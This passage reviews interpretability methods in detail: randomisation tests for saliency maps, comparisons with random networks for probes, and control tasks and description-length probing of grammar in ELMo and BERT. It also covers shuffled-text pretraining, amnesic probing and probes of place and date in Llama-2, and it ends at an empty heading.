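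When Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map rated most important, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the trained network's output substantially better than the gradient did. The randomisation test ranks these two methods in the opposite order. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map depends on the weights at all. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the measurement instead. One of their versions averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. For one network, this reduced the largest gap in SSIM between methods from about 0.50 to 0.46, so noise explained only a small part of the gap. Another version measures how much more disordered the map becomes when all the weights are random, rather than how similar the maps are.

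### How researchers use the test in 2026

The test is now routine for new saliency methods, mostly in the limited role that its critics proposed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, treats both of Adebayo's tests as necessary but not sufficient. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), the researchers worried that their maps looked like the output of an edge detector, so they randomised all the weights at once and compared maps for 100 photographs. The regions selected before and after overlapped in only 4% of their combined area, which rules out a pure edge detector.

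Many studies now report several measures of similarity, which is necessary because a single measure can mislead. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but the rank correlation of their values was −0.163, and the top tenth of locations overlapped by 11%, about what chance would give. The cosine similarity alone would suggest that almost nothing had changed, because smooth maps score high on it even when they highlight different places. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder's criticism. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), on networks that model the Earth system, also compares random networks with one another, which shows how similar two maps are when neither network has learned anything.

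A saliency map can pass the randomisation test and still misstate what the network used. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, studied classifiers that explain a decision by crediting parts of an object, such as a bird's head. When they painted over a part with the image's average colour, one existing classifier still credited that part with 99% of its original evidence, which must have come from the rest of the image. Their own classifier passes the randomisation test and, more informatively, its explanations predict the effect of removing a part, with a rank correlation of 0.94 against at most 0.34 for its competitors.

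### What an untrained network preserves

The test is not trivial, because random layers largely preserve which inputs are the same and which are similar. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, proved that a wide random layer approximately preserves the distances between its inputs, and that one can approximately recover the inputs from its output. The approximation is better for wider layers and worse for more varied data. Layers that set negative values to zero also compress angles. By the paper's approximate formula, two inputs 20 degrees apart come out about 19 degrees apart, and two at right angles about 72 degrees apart. Near neighbours remain near neighbours, but all the inputs move closer together over many layers. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports this contraction in random Transformers. A probe can partly undo the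 contraction by using large weights to magnify small differences.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce the same final activations in a language model. For any two prompts, the proof treats the squared distance between their final activations as a function of the weights. This function is smooth enough that, unless it is zero for all weights, it has probability zero of being zero at randomly drawn weights. Since one can construct weights that give the two prompts different final activations, random weights also do so with probability one. The usual training procedures preserve this property.

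The proof shows that the presence of information in activations means little. Anything one can work out from a text can in principle also be worked out from the activations of a trained or an untrained model processing that text, so the two networks have what Garg calls the same ceiling. Training can still change how easily a simple probe recovers the information.

A random network gives each word a random code, and the average of its activations over a film review retains an imprecise record of which words occurred. A linear probe trained on reviews labelled by sentiment can learn that the code for "awful" goes with negative reviews, which makes it a kind of word-count classifier. But random codes contain no co-occurrence statistics, so the probe can't use them to infer that "awful" resembles "dreadful". A trained network could therefore outscore a random one just by learning the word associations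 that GloVe also captures. To show that it has learned more than these associations, a researcher also needs to compare it with word vectors.

### The dead salmon and the random BERT

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal correlated with the task. The analysis tested many small volumes separately, and some passed the significance threshold through noise alone. Correcting for the number of comparisons would have removed these false positives.

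*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and a deeper one. Its equivalent of the dead salmon is BERT, a Google language model, with all its weights randomised. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged each layer's activations over the words in each sentence. They tested each of the main components of these averages for correlation with the reviewer's verdict, and some correlated at p < 0.05. A probe trained on a layer's activations also predicted the verdict on held-out sentences better than guessing.

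The two results have different causes. The correlations arise by chance, as in the salmon study. Among 100 unrelated comparisons, about five will have p-values below 0.05, and the researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons. The probe's success may come from the words, which predict the verdict and can still be detected after the random layers. If so, the correction would not remove it, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the random BERT represents sentiment. Researchers have found similar successes with random sentence encoders, sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into many candidate features) and methods that match a network to an algorithm.

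### A test against many random networks

A better comparison for a probe's score is therefore the score it gets on random networks. The test proposed in *Dead Salmons* has four steps:

1. Run the method on the trained network and record a score T, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Draw new random weights B times, each time for a network of the same design.
3. Run the whole method on each random network, including the training of a new probe, and record its score.
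4. Compute p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be like one more random draw, and it and the B random networks would all be equally likely to rank first. With 20 random networks, the trained one would rank first with probability 1/21, or 0.048. Twenty draws can therefore give a p-value below 0.05, but only if the trained network beats all of them. If one random network matches it, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095.

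More random draws lower the smallest possible p-value without making the effect larger. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), which compares a chosen window of a network with random windows of the same width, the minimum is 0.032 with 30 draws and 0.020 with 50. Testing many layers also raises the chance of a false positive, as in the salmon study. Standard BERT has 12 layers, so the simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold of 0.05 by 12. A p-value that low requires at least 239 random networks.

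The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. On the sentiment task, which used 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. This shows that most of what looked like a large effect came from using guessing as the baseline. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers and a larger sample might separate them.

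For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, probes on 500 sentences did best in BERT's middle layers, and only those layers still scored significantly higher than the random networks. The effect was again much smaller against the random networks than against a simple baseline. Much of the information is available from the words themselves, so the other layers also contain it, but the comparison doesn't show that training made it easier to read from them.

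The last task, taken from Gurnee and Tegmark, was to predict the coordinates of places from their names, using a small language model called Pythia-160m. Here the researchers kept the trained embeddings, the vectors with which the model first represents each token, and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings alone gave an R-squared of about 0.45, close to what Barenholtz got from averaged word vectors. After the random layers, it fell to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end the difference was about 25 standard deviations. That number is so large because the standard deviation is measured across random networks, which varied little. It is strong evidence that the trained layers help predict location, but the gain in R-squared is the measure of how much they help.

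### Nulls that keep part of the network

A fully random network differs from a trained one in every respect, so outperforming it reveals little about what training contributed. *Dead Salmons* also suggests weaker nulls, which are comparison systems that destroy only part of what the network has learned.

| Null | What it preserves | What a difference from it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Random layers above trained embeddings | What the model learned about separate tokens | The trained layers add something |
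| One block reinitialised | Everything learned in the other blocks | The result depends on that block |
| Activations rotated at random | All distances and angles between activations | The result depends on particular directions |
| Partly trained checkpoint | What the network learned early | Later training added something |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its inputs | The probe did more than fit arbitrary labels |

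The right null depends on the method being tested. A random rotation mixes values across neurons, but a linear probe can rotate its own weights to match, and the usual penalty on large weights does not change under rotation. The probe's score therefore stays the same, so this null cannot test it. Rotation can test claims about single neurons or about how two components fit together. For example, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how well the output of one attention head in the language model GPT-2 aligned with the input of a later one. The alignment was 15.7 standard deviations above the average for 4,000 random rotations.

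Sometimes the best comparison is another trained network. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) studies how well small language models predict recordings of brain activity. It uses random networks to test whether training adds anything beyond the network's architecture, its tokenizer and the fitted probe. But its main comparison is between models trained in the same way on simple stories and on computer code. This isolates the effect of the training content, which a comparison with a random network cannot do.

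### When several explanations fit equally well

Beating a null does not make an explanation correct. *Dead Salmons* distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- Estimation error: the result varies with the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the researcher did not correct for multiple comparisons.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
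- Mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, a probe can read a concept, and the researcher reports that the network computes it.

The researchers consider non-identifiability the deepest of these problems, because more data of the same kind does not remove it. They treat an explanation e as a simplified model that should answer questions about the network, and define its error as

L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

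where D measures the disagreement and the average runs over a chosen distribution of questions q. An explanation is identifiable if only one candidate minimises this error, apart from differences that one has agreed to ignore.

A small example shows how this can fail. A network receives an input X that is 0 or 1, copies it to two internal nodes A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. To find the responsible circuit, a researcher switches off everything outside a candidate and checks whether the output stays the same. It does with A alone, with B alone and with both. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and because they are interchangeable, no unbiased preference can choose between them. But if the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only B predicts 0. Doing the same to B rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the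 circuit with both nodes. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

*Dead Salmons* calls this situation overdetermination, because each pathway is sufficient by itself, and recommends asking more searching questions. Probes more often face underspecification, in which many formulas fit the same data but only some carry over to new cases. Restricting the permitted formulas helps with this. When neither remedy leaves a single explanation, the researchers want studies to report all the remaining ones.

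The researchers classify the random BERT as a combination of estimation error and a mismatch between measurement and claim, not as an example of non-identifiability. Their evidence for non-identifiability comes from other work, such as exhaustive studies of small networks by Méloux and colleagues, which found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour. This is good evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't show that non-identifiability is the root cause of most failures in interpretability.

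*Dead Salmons* argues that the improvements in methods so far, such as limits on the capacity of probes and comparisons with random networks, are statistical remedies that researchers keep reinventing for each method. This is its reply to critics who might say that the field needs better methods, not more statistics. Even if a network implements one true algorithm, as a realist might insist, the evidence must still single that algorithm out, which is again the question of identifiability. Others would choose the simplest explanation, but simplicity cannot break the tie between A and B. Bordt and colleagues propose treating explanations as descriptive statistics of a function, without causal claims. *Dead Salmons* accepts this for claims about what a network does on given inputs, but not for claims that a component carries out a step, because those concern what would happen if the component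 were changed. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses.

The remaining objection comes from engineers who judge explanations by their usefulness. *Dead Salmons* replies that a benchmark of usefulness without a null can also reward an artefact. This reply is less convincing to someone who only needs a working filter for negative reviews, although the null would still show that counting words might do the job with less computation.

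## Grammar in ELMo and BERT: control tasks, random encoders and shuffled text

Many of the standard checks on probes come from a dispute about grammar. ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018, improved results on many language tasks, and researchers probed them to find out what they had learned. ELMo has two layers of LSTMs above its word vectors and reads each sentence in both directions. BERT is a Transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. On articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, a linear probe on ELMo's first layer gives the right part of speech for 97.2% of words, using 45 tags that also separate, for example, singular from plural nouns. Other probes find each word's head, the word it depends on grammatically. In "the dog barked", the head of "dog" is "barked". Tenney and colleagues concluded in 2019 that BERT "rediscovers the classical NLP pipeline", the steps from tagging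 words to parsing sentences that engineers used to program separately. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) quote and dispute that claim in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*.

Parts of speech are easy to guess because most words nearly always have the same one. Giving every word its most common tag is right about 90% of the time, so any evidence that a model has learned more than this must come from the last few percentage points of accuracy.

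Several controls from this dispute are still in use, including the random networks in *Dead Salmons* and Barenholtz's static word vectors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a description-length probe, which measures how hard a property is to learn from the activations.

### Untrained encoders

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared LSTM encoders trained on different tasks, such as translation, predicting words and reproducing the input, with a baseline of encoders with random weights. Their probe, a small network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, predicted parts of speech and "supertags", a set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The table gives the percentage of labels the probe predicted correctly from the best layer of each encoder.

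| Labels | Probe's training data | Most common tag for each word | Untrained encoder | Best trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | All | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Parts of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 79.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags | All | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the data, the untrained encoder beat the baseline of guessing the most common tag by more than half the best encoder's margin. It also beat every encoder trained to reproduce its input, so someone looking only at accuracy would conclude that this kind of training destroys grammatical information. With 1% of the data, the untrained encoder did worse than the baseline, while the best trained encoder lost only about 2 points of accuracy on parts of speech and 9 on supertags.

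Zhang and Bowman suspected that a random encoder preserves information about which words are nearby, and that a probe with enough examples can use this to memorise which word combinations go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify the words near a given position. The untrained encoders did better than any trained one, so the trained encoders' advantage in tagging can't come from preserving more information about nearby words. Training made grammatical information easier to use, but about 94% of the tagging score did not require training.

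### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and randomised the labels instead. For parts of speech, the procedure is:

1. Draw a random tag for every distinct word, using the tag frequencies of the real data. "Dog" might become a preposition and "the" an adverb.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context.
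3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Knowing that "dog" and "cat" are both nouns does not help the probe predict their random tags. It has to identify each word and remember its tag, so its score measures how much it can memorise. If every occurrence of a word had a new random tag, the probe could learn nothing that carried over to the test sentences.

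| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The hidden layer of 1,000 units raises the probe's accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 on random ones. Tagging needs little of this extra capacity, since ten units do almost as well. Dropout, a popular way to constrain probes by switching off random units during training, did not make the multilayer tagging probes more selective.

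Finding each word's grammatical head is harder. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word one of three rules: its head is always itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. The simplest probe found 89.0% of the real heads and 82.4% of the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer found 92.3% and 93.0%, a selectivity of −0.7. Its 3.3-point advantage on real heads might reflect grammar in the representations that the simplest probe can't extract, or patterns that the larger probe learned during its own training.

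Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo with an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained word vectors, using the simplest probe for each task.

| Activations | Tag accuracy | Tag selectivity | Head accuracy | Head selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 79.9 | −4.3 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 | 6.7 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 84.5 | 6.2 |

In part-of-speech tagging, ELMo's second layer beats the untrained LSTM by only 0.3 points, and it falls 0.1 points behind when the probe has a hidden layer. But the second layer's selectivity is much higher. Hewitt and Liang infer that words are harder to identify from this layer, so the probe must be relying on something else, presumably a representation of part of speech. Training improves the prediction of syntactic heads by up to 10 points, so head prediction is better evidence of learned grammar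 than tagging.

However, selectivity also rises when a layer retains less information about word identity. Between ELMo's first and second layers, accuracy fell by 6.0 points on random tags and by 0.6 on real ones. The higher selectivity therefore does not mean that the second layer encodes more grammatical information.

### Objections to selectivity

Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a representation encodes grammar or the probe has just learned the task. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) call this a false dichotomy. They define what activations R reveal about a tag T as their mutual information,

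I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activations. A probe's average surprisal can't be lower than H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the most accurate probe gives the best one. On this view, there is no reason to prefer a small probe.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control tasks themselves. A lookup table with no trained weights gets the random tag right for every word in its training data, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing ones that memorise badly. But memorising words is part of knowing a language. Control tasks also give each word a fixed tag, which removes the ambiguity that makes context necessary. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music", but a control task gives it the same tag in both.

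Hewitt and Liang gave one argument for small probes that did not depend on selectivity scores. Their larger probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the correct tag is singular. They suspected that the probe had created this distinction itself by combining a sign that the word was plural with a sign that it was a name. Pimentel and colleagues correctly reply that larger probes make fewer mistakes overall, but if Hewitt and Liang's suspicion is right, a more accurate probe can still be less reliable as evidence of what the network represents.

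On the information-theoretic view, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, because different sentences almost always produce different activations. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much grammar depends on context, and would reveal nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues, who hold this view, accept that consequence and conclude that researchers should instead try to define how easy information is to extract.

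Their experiment compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of static word vectors, in eleven languages. BERT gave higher estimates of the information about parts of speech in only five. In Turkish, its estimate was 0.13 bits lower than fastText's. The true amount cannot be lower for BERT, because its activations determine the word and hence the word's fastText vector. The information was harder for the probes to extract from BERT. BERT did better in all eleven languages on dependency labels, which describe how a word relates to its head, for example as its subject.

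Pimentel and colleagues stress that BERT added at most 12% there, but that is a share of the total uncertainty about the label. In English, fastText left 1.00 bits of uncertainty and BERT left 0.45, so BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that remained with static vectors. This second comparison is more relevant to a claim about context.

Another objection is that control accuracy may not measure the probe at all. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, compared ordinary probes on GPT-2 with a method that has no separate classifier. In that method, they put a trained prefix, equivalent to 200 extra tokens, in front of the input, and GPT-2 produced the label. The table gives accuracies on real and random part-of-speech tags.

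| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

The prefix is the least selective of the three methods on the control task, with a gap of 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. But it does best on the comparison with a random network, because it can do almost nothing with one (always guessing the most common tag is right 12.6% of the time). Li and colleagues point out that if accuracy on random tags measured only the probe's ability to memorise, it should not depend on the network, but it fell sharply for all three methods with a random network.

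Hewitt and Liang's own results support the same conclusion. The selectivities they report imply that the same linear probe got 75.7% of the random tags right on the untrained LSTM and 65.2% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation. It can show that a probe memorises easily, but it can't separate the network's contribution to a score from the probe's.

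### Measuring effort with description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure of effort. Suppose Alice has the activations and the correct tags, while Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. In the version that is easier to carry out, the online code, they proceed as follows:

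1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags without any help from a probe, which costs log₂ K bits per tag when there are K possible tags.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the tags sent so far.
3. Alice sends the next block. A tag to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so one at 0.5 costs 1 bit and one at 0.99 costs about 0.014.
4. They retrain and repeat, with blocks that roughly double in size, until Bob has all the tags.

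The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1)

where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If the activations have a clear structure, the probe learns it early and the remaining tags are cheap. Random tags stay expensive, because each new word brings a tag that no earlier example could predict. A second version, the variational code, adds the cost of describing the probe's weights to the cost of the tags. Together the two codes account for both the small training sets of Zhang and Bowman and the small probes of Hewitt and Liang.

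The method corrects cases where accuracy wrongly ranks random tags above real ones. On ELMo's word vectors, below the LSTM layers, a large probe got 96.3% of random tags right but only 93.7% of real ones. The online code needed 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. The gap was wider on the first LSTM layer, with 515 kilobits for the random tags and 96 for the real ones. Voita and Titov repeated the word-vector comparison with ten probe designs. The random tags had higher accuracy in eight of them but never a shorter code.

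Code length also separates trained networks from random ones, but its two versions give different sizes for the gap. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors, randomised everything above them and probed for the type of each phrase, such as noun phrase or verb phrase. The table gives the code lengths in kilobits.

| Code | Word vectors only | Random first layer | Trained first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
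| Online | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Variational | 1,181 | 877 | 603 |

The random layer's saving is 12% of the trained layer's under the online code and 53% under the variational code. The two codes, which Voita and Titov describe as agreeing, agree on which network does better but not on the size of the difference.

### Conditional probing

Comparing a layer with a baseline can also hide what the layer contributes. Imagine a layer that marks the part of speech only of ambiguous words. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on this layer would score below one on static word vectors, and the comparison would suggest that the layer has nothing to add. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore give the baseline to both probes:

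conditional score = Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

Here B is the word vector, R is the layer's activations, Perf is the probe's performance, and the zeros take the place of R. The score then measures what the layer adds to the word vector, without penalizing the layer for omitting what the word vector already supplies.

Hewitt and colleagues justify this with a kind of information that takes the probe's limits into account. Instead of the true remaining uncertainty, they use the lowest average surprisal that any probe in a chosen family V can reach:

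H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of E[−log f(Y | R)]

This answers the puzzle of Pimentel and colleagues. An encrypted document and its plain text contain the same information about the document's topic, but a linear probe can extract it only from the plain text. On this account, BERT can be useful by making grammar accessible, even if it contains no more information about grammar than the sentence does. The choice of probe family then becomes part of the claim, because saying that a linear probe can use the information is a hypothesis about how the network arranges it.

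In ELMo, the usual method of subtracting baseline performance gives the first layer 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the word vectors and the second 0.16, while the conditional scores are 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the second layer's apparent deficit therefore came from losing information that the word vectors already had. The first layer still scores slightly higher, despite its lower selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's experiment. In RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, part-of-speech information that depends on context also lasts into deeper layers than the usual subtraction suggests.

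However, a positive conditional score does not show that training was responsible. With static vectors as the baseline, the score includes anything the layer preserves about the neighbouring words, and Zhang and Bowman's untrained encoders preserved a great deal. To rule this out, a researcher would have to calculate the score for random networks too.

### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

Sinha and colleagues changed the pretraining text. English grammar depends heavily on word order, so they pretrained RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words of every sentence so that none stayed in place. The network could still learn which words occur together, but not how they are normally arranged. In other versions, they kept some runs of up to four words intact. As a baseline, they pretrained a network on words drawn at random according to their frequency, which also removes co-occurrence.

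They then fine-tuned each network by continuing its training on a specific task, using normal sentences. They also trained probes on the networks without fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Normal text | Shuffled sentences | Words drawn by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: does one sentence follow from another? | 86.1 | 82.6 | 71.9 |
| Fine-tuning: are two sentences with similar words paraphrases? | 94.5 | 89.7 | 58.6 |
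| Non-linear probe: find each word's head | 87.0 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| No probe: choose the right form of a verb | 91.2 | 59.0 | 65.4 |

Shuffling lowered scores by an average of 3.3 points across the fine-tuning tasks that they scored by accuracy. The result on the paraphrase test is surprising because its designers meant it to require word order, as in distinguishing between a train from Paris to Rome and one going the other way. Part of the explanation is that the networks learned about order during fine-tuning. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning sentences as well, scores dropped noticeably on most tasks, including the paraphrase test. Two tasks, matching questions with each other and matching questions with answers, hardly needed word order.

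Probes can score well at finding heads even when the network hasn't learned English sentence structure. A network pretrained on randomly combined words can't have learned that structure, yet a probe trained on it found 80% of the heads, slightly more than after pretraining on shuffled sentences. The probe must have learned most of the structure from its own training sentences, using the identities and positions of the words. When predicting the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, probes did better on the shuffled network than on the normal one (40% against 36%).

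The verb test requires no trained probe because it directly compares the probabilities that a network gives to two forms of a verb, where chance is 50%. In "the keys to the cabinet are", a network that has learned the grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is", despite the nearer singular noun. Normal pretraining did far better than shuffled pretraining on this test, and also on a second set of grammatical contrasts, where it scored 88% against 71%. On a third set, which replaced the original words with random substitutes, the two scored about the same, but the results varied widely between runs.

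Sinha and colleagues conclude that models like BERT succeed largely because of rich co-occurrence statistics, which give fine-tuning a good starting point. Their results show that high scores on these tasks, or from probes that predict heads, are poor evidence that a model has learned grammar. But the verb test indicates that a normally trained model has learned something about sentence structure that the shuffled model has not, so the results don't show that normal training fails to teach grammar. The shuffled model can also learn much richer statistics than static vectors like GloVe's, because it combines all the words of a sentence when it fills a gap.

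### Information that a network doesn't use

None of these controls shows whether a network uses the grammar that a probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained LSTM networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs of past-tense sentences. A probe on one of these networks still told past from present with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. The probe could not have memorised the words that revealed the tense, because they differed between its training and test sentences.

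Most of this information came from the GloVe vectors the networks started with. When they started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63% for both kinds of training, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In an artificial task on strings of letters, Ravichander and colleagues inserted an irrelevant letter "c" into half the strings at random. A probe could detect it well above chance, though less reliably in smaller networks. A network with spare capacity may keep information because nothing in its training removes it.

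In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly measured how much BERT uses a property by deleting it from the last layer and checking how well BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear classifier for the property, removed the directions it relied on, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until the classifiers did no better than always guessing the most common value. As a control, they separately removed the same number of random directions, since any deletion may do damage. The first test used sentences with every word visible, so BERT only had to reproduce the word at each position.

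| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removing random directions | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |

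A probe can detect the start of a phrase much better than guessing, which is right 59% of the time, but deleting this information did no harm. Deleting part of speech did far more damage than deleting random directions. Other information deleted along with the tags could have caused this damage, so Elazar and colleagues gave the correct tags back to BERT and retrained its output layer, and its accuracy recovered fully. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion, although six is a small sample.

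Elazar and colleagues also count dependency labels among the properties that BERT needs. The evidence for this is weak, because their procedure for removing the labels deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and deleting the same number at random did nearly as much damage. When the researchers hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its original training, the two kinds of deletion had exactly the same effect.

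Hiding the words also changed the result for phrase boundaries. Deleting information about where phrases start now lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and deleting information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than those from random deletion. Part of speech still mattered far more, since deleting it lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which a deletion at the last layer would not affect.

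## Places and dates in Llama-2

Unlike grammar, locations and dates are facts about the world, so a model that represents them has learned about more than language. Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that language models such as Llama-2 "possess basic ingredients of a world model". They don't claim that the models have a complete world model, which would also have to capture how events cause one another.

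### Scores, missing countries and single neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names, with a location or a date for each name. They excluded obscure places from the worldwide list by requiring a Wikipedia article with at least 5,000 views in three years. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD, and the headlines come from the *New York Times*. The table gives the R-squared of linear probes on the smallest and largest Llama-2 models (7 billion and 70 billion weights).

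| Names | Number | Probe's target | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Coordinates | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Coordinates | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Coordinates | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
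| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. Small neural networks did little better than linear probes, and worse on some lists. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably.

A probe can score well on places by attaching coordinates to country labels. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country, then tested them on that country. They measured proximity error, the share of places predicted to be closer to the target's true position than the target itself was predicted to be. Random guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the error was 0.07 when the country was in the training data and 0.16 when it was missing. Leaving out a century of historical figures made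 almost no difference (0.115 and 0.119). Leaving out a borough of New York raised the error from 0.26 to 0.43, not far from random guessing.

When a country was left out of training, the probes tended to put it in the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that Llama-2 has its own coordinate system and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They concede that labels for larger regions could produce the same result. Word associations could also produce it. If Belgian place names share much of their vocabulary with French and Dutch ones, a probe trained without Belgium will put it near France and the Netherlands, whether or not the model has a map.

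The model might also store the latitudes of cities and lakes in unrelated ways, which a probe could combine. Probes trained without one type of place still worked on that type, although the error for the largest model rose from 0.11 to 0.15. Leaving out songs, films or books in the same way raised the error more, from 0.16 to 0.27.

These probing results don't show that Llama-2 uses the information. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe, and found some that track location or date. One neuron in Llama-2-7B has a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. When they prompted the model with a work's title and creator followed by "was written in 19", and set this neuron to different values, its prediction of the decade changed.

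They also switched off four such neurons, one at a time, and for each one listed the ten passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one location neuron, all ten passages describe climates. For another, the correct next word is "Europe" in five of the ten. For the neuron that shifted the predicted decade, only two of the ten passages continue with part of a date, and most of the others continue with a title. Gurnee and Tegmark call the existence of these neurons very strong evidence that the model uses features for space and time. The experiments show that these neurons affect the output, but a neuron that separates tropical from temperate places, or Europe from everywhere else, would produce the location results without encoding a coordinate.

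The same ambiguity affects an experiment by Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, on two language models with fewer than 2 billion weights. When they changed the activations for a city's name to make a coordinate probe more accurate, the models predicted the city's country better, and the opposite change made the predictions worse. Location-related directions therefore influence these models' predictions. But moving the activations for Osaka towards Japan's coordinates probably also moves them towards the activations for other Japanese cities, so the experiment would have the same result if the models stored only countries.

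### Word vectors for the same names

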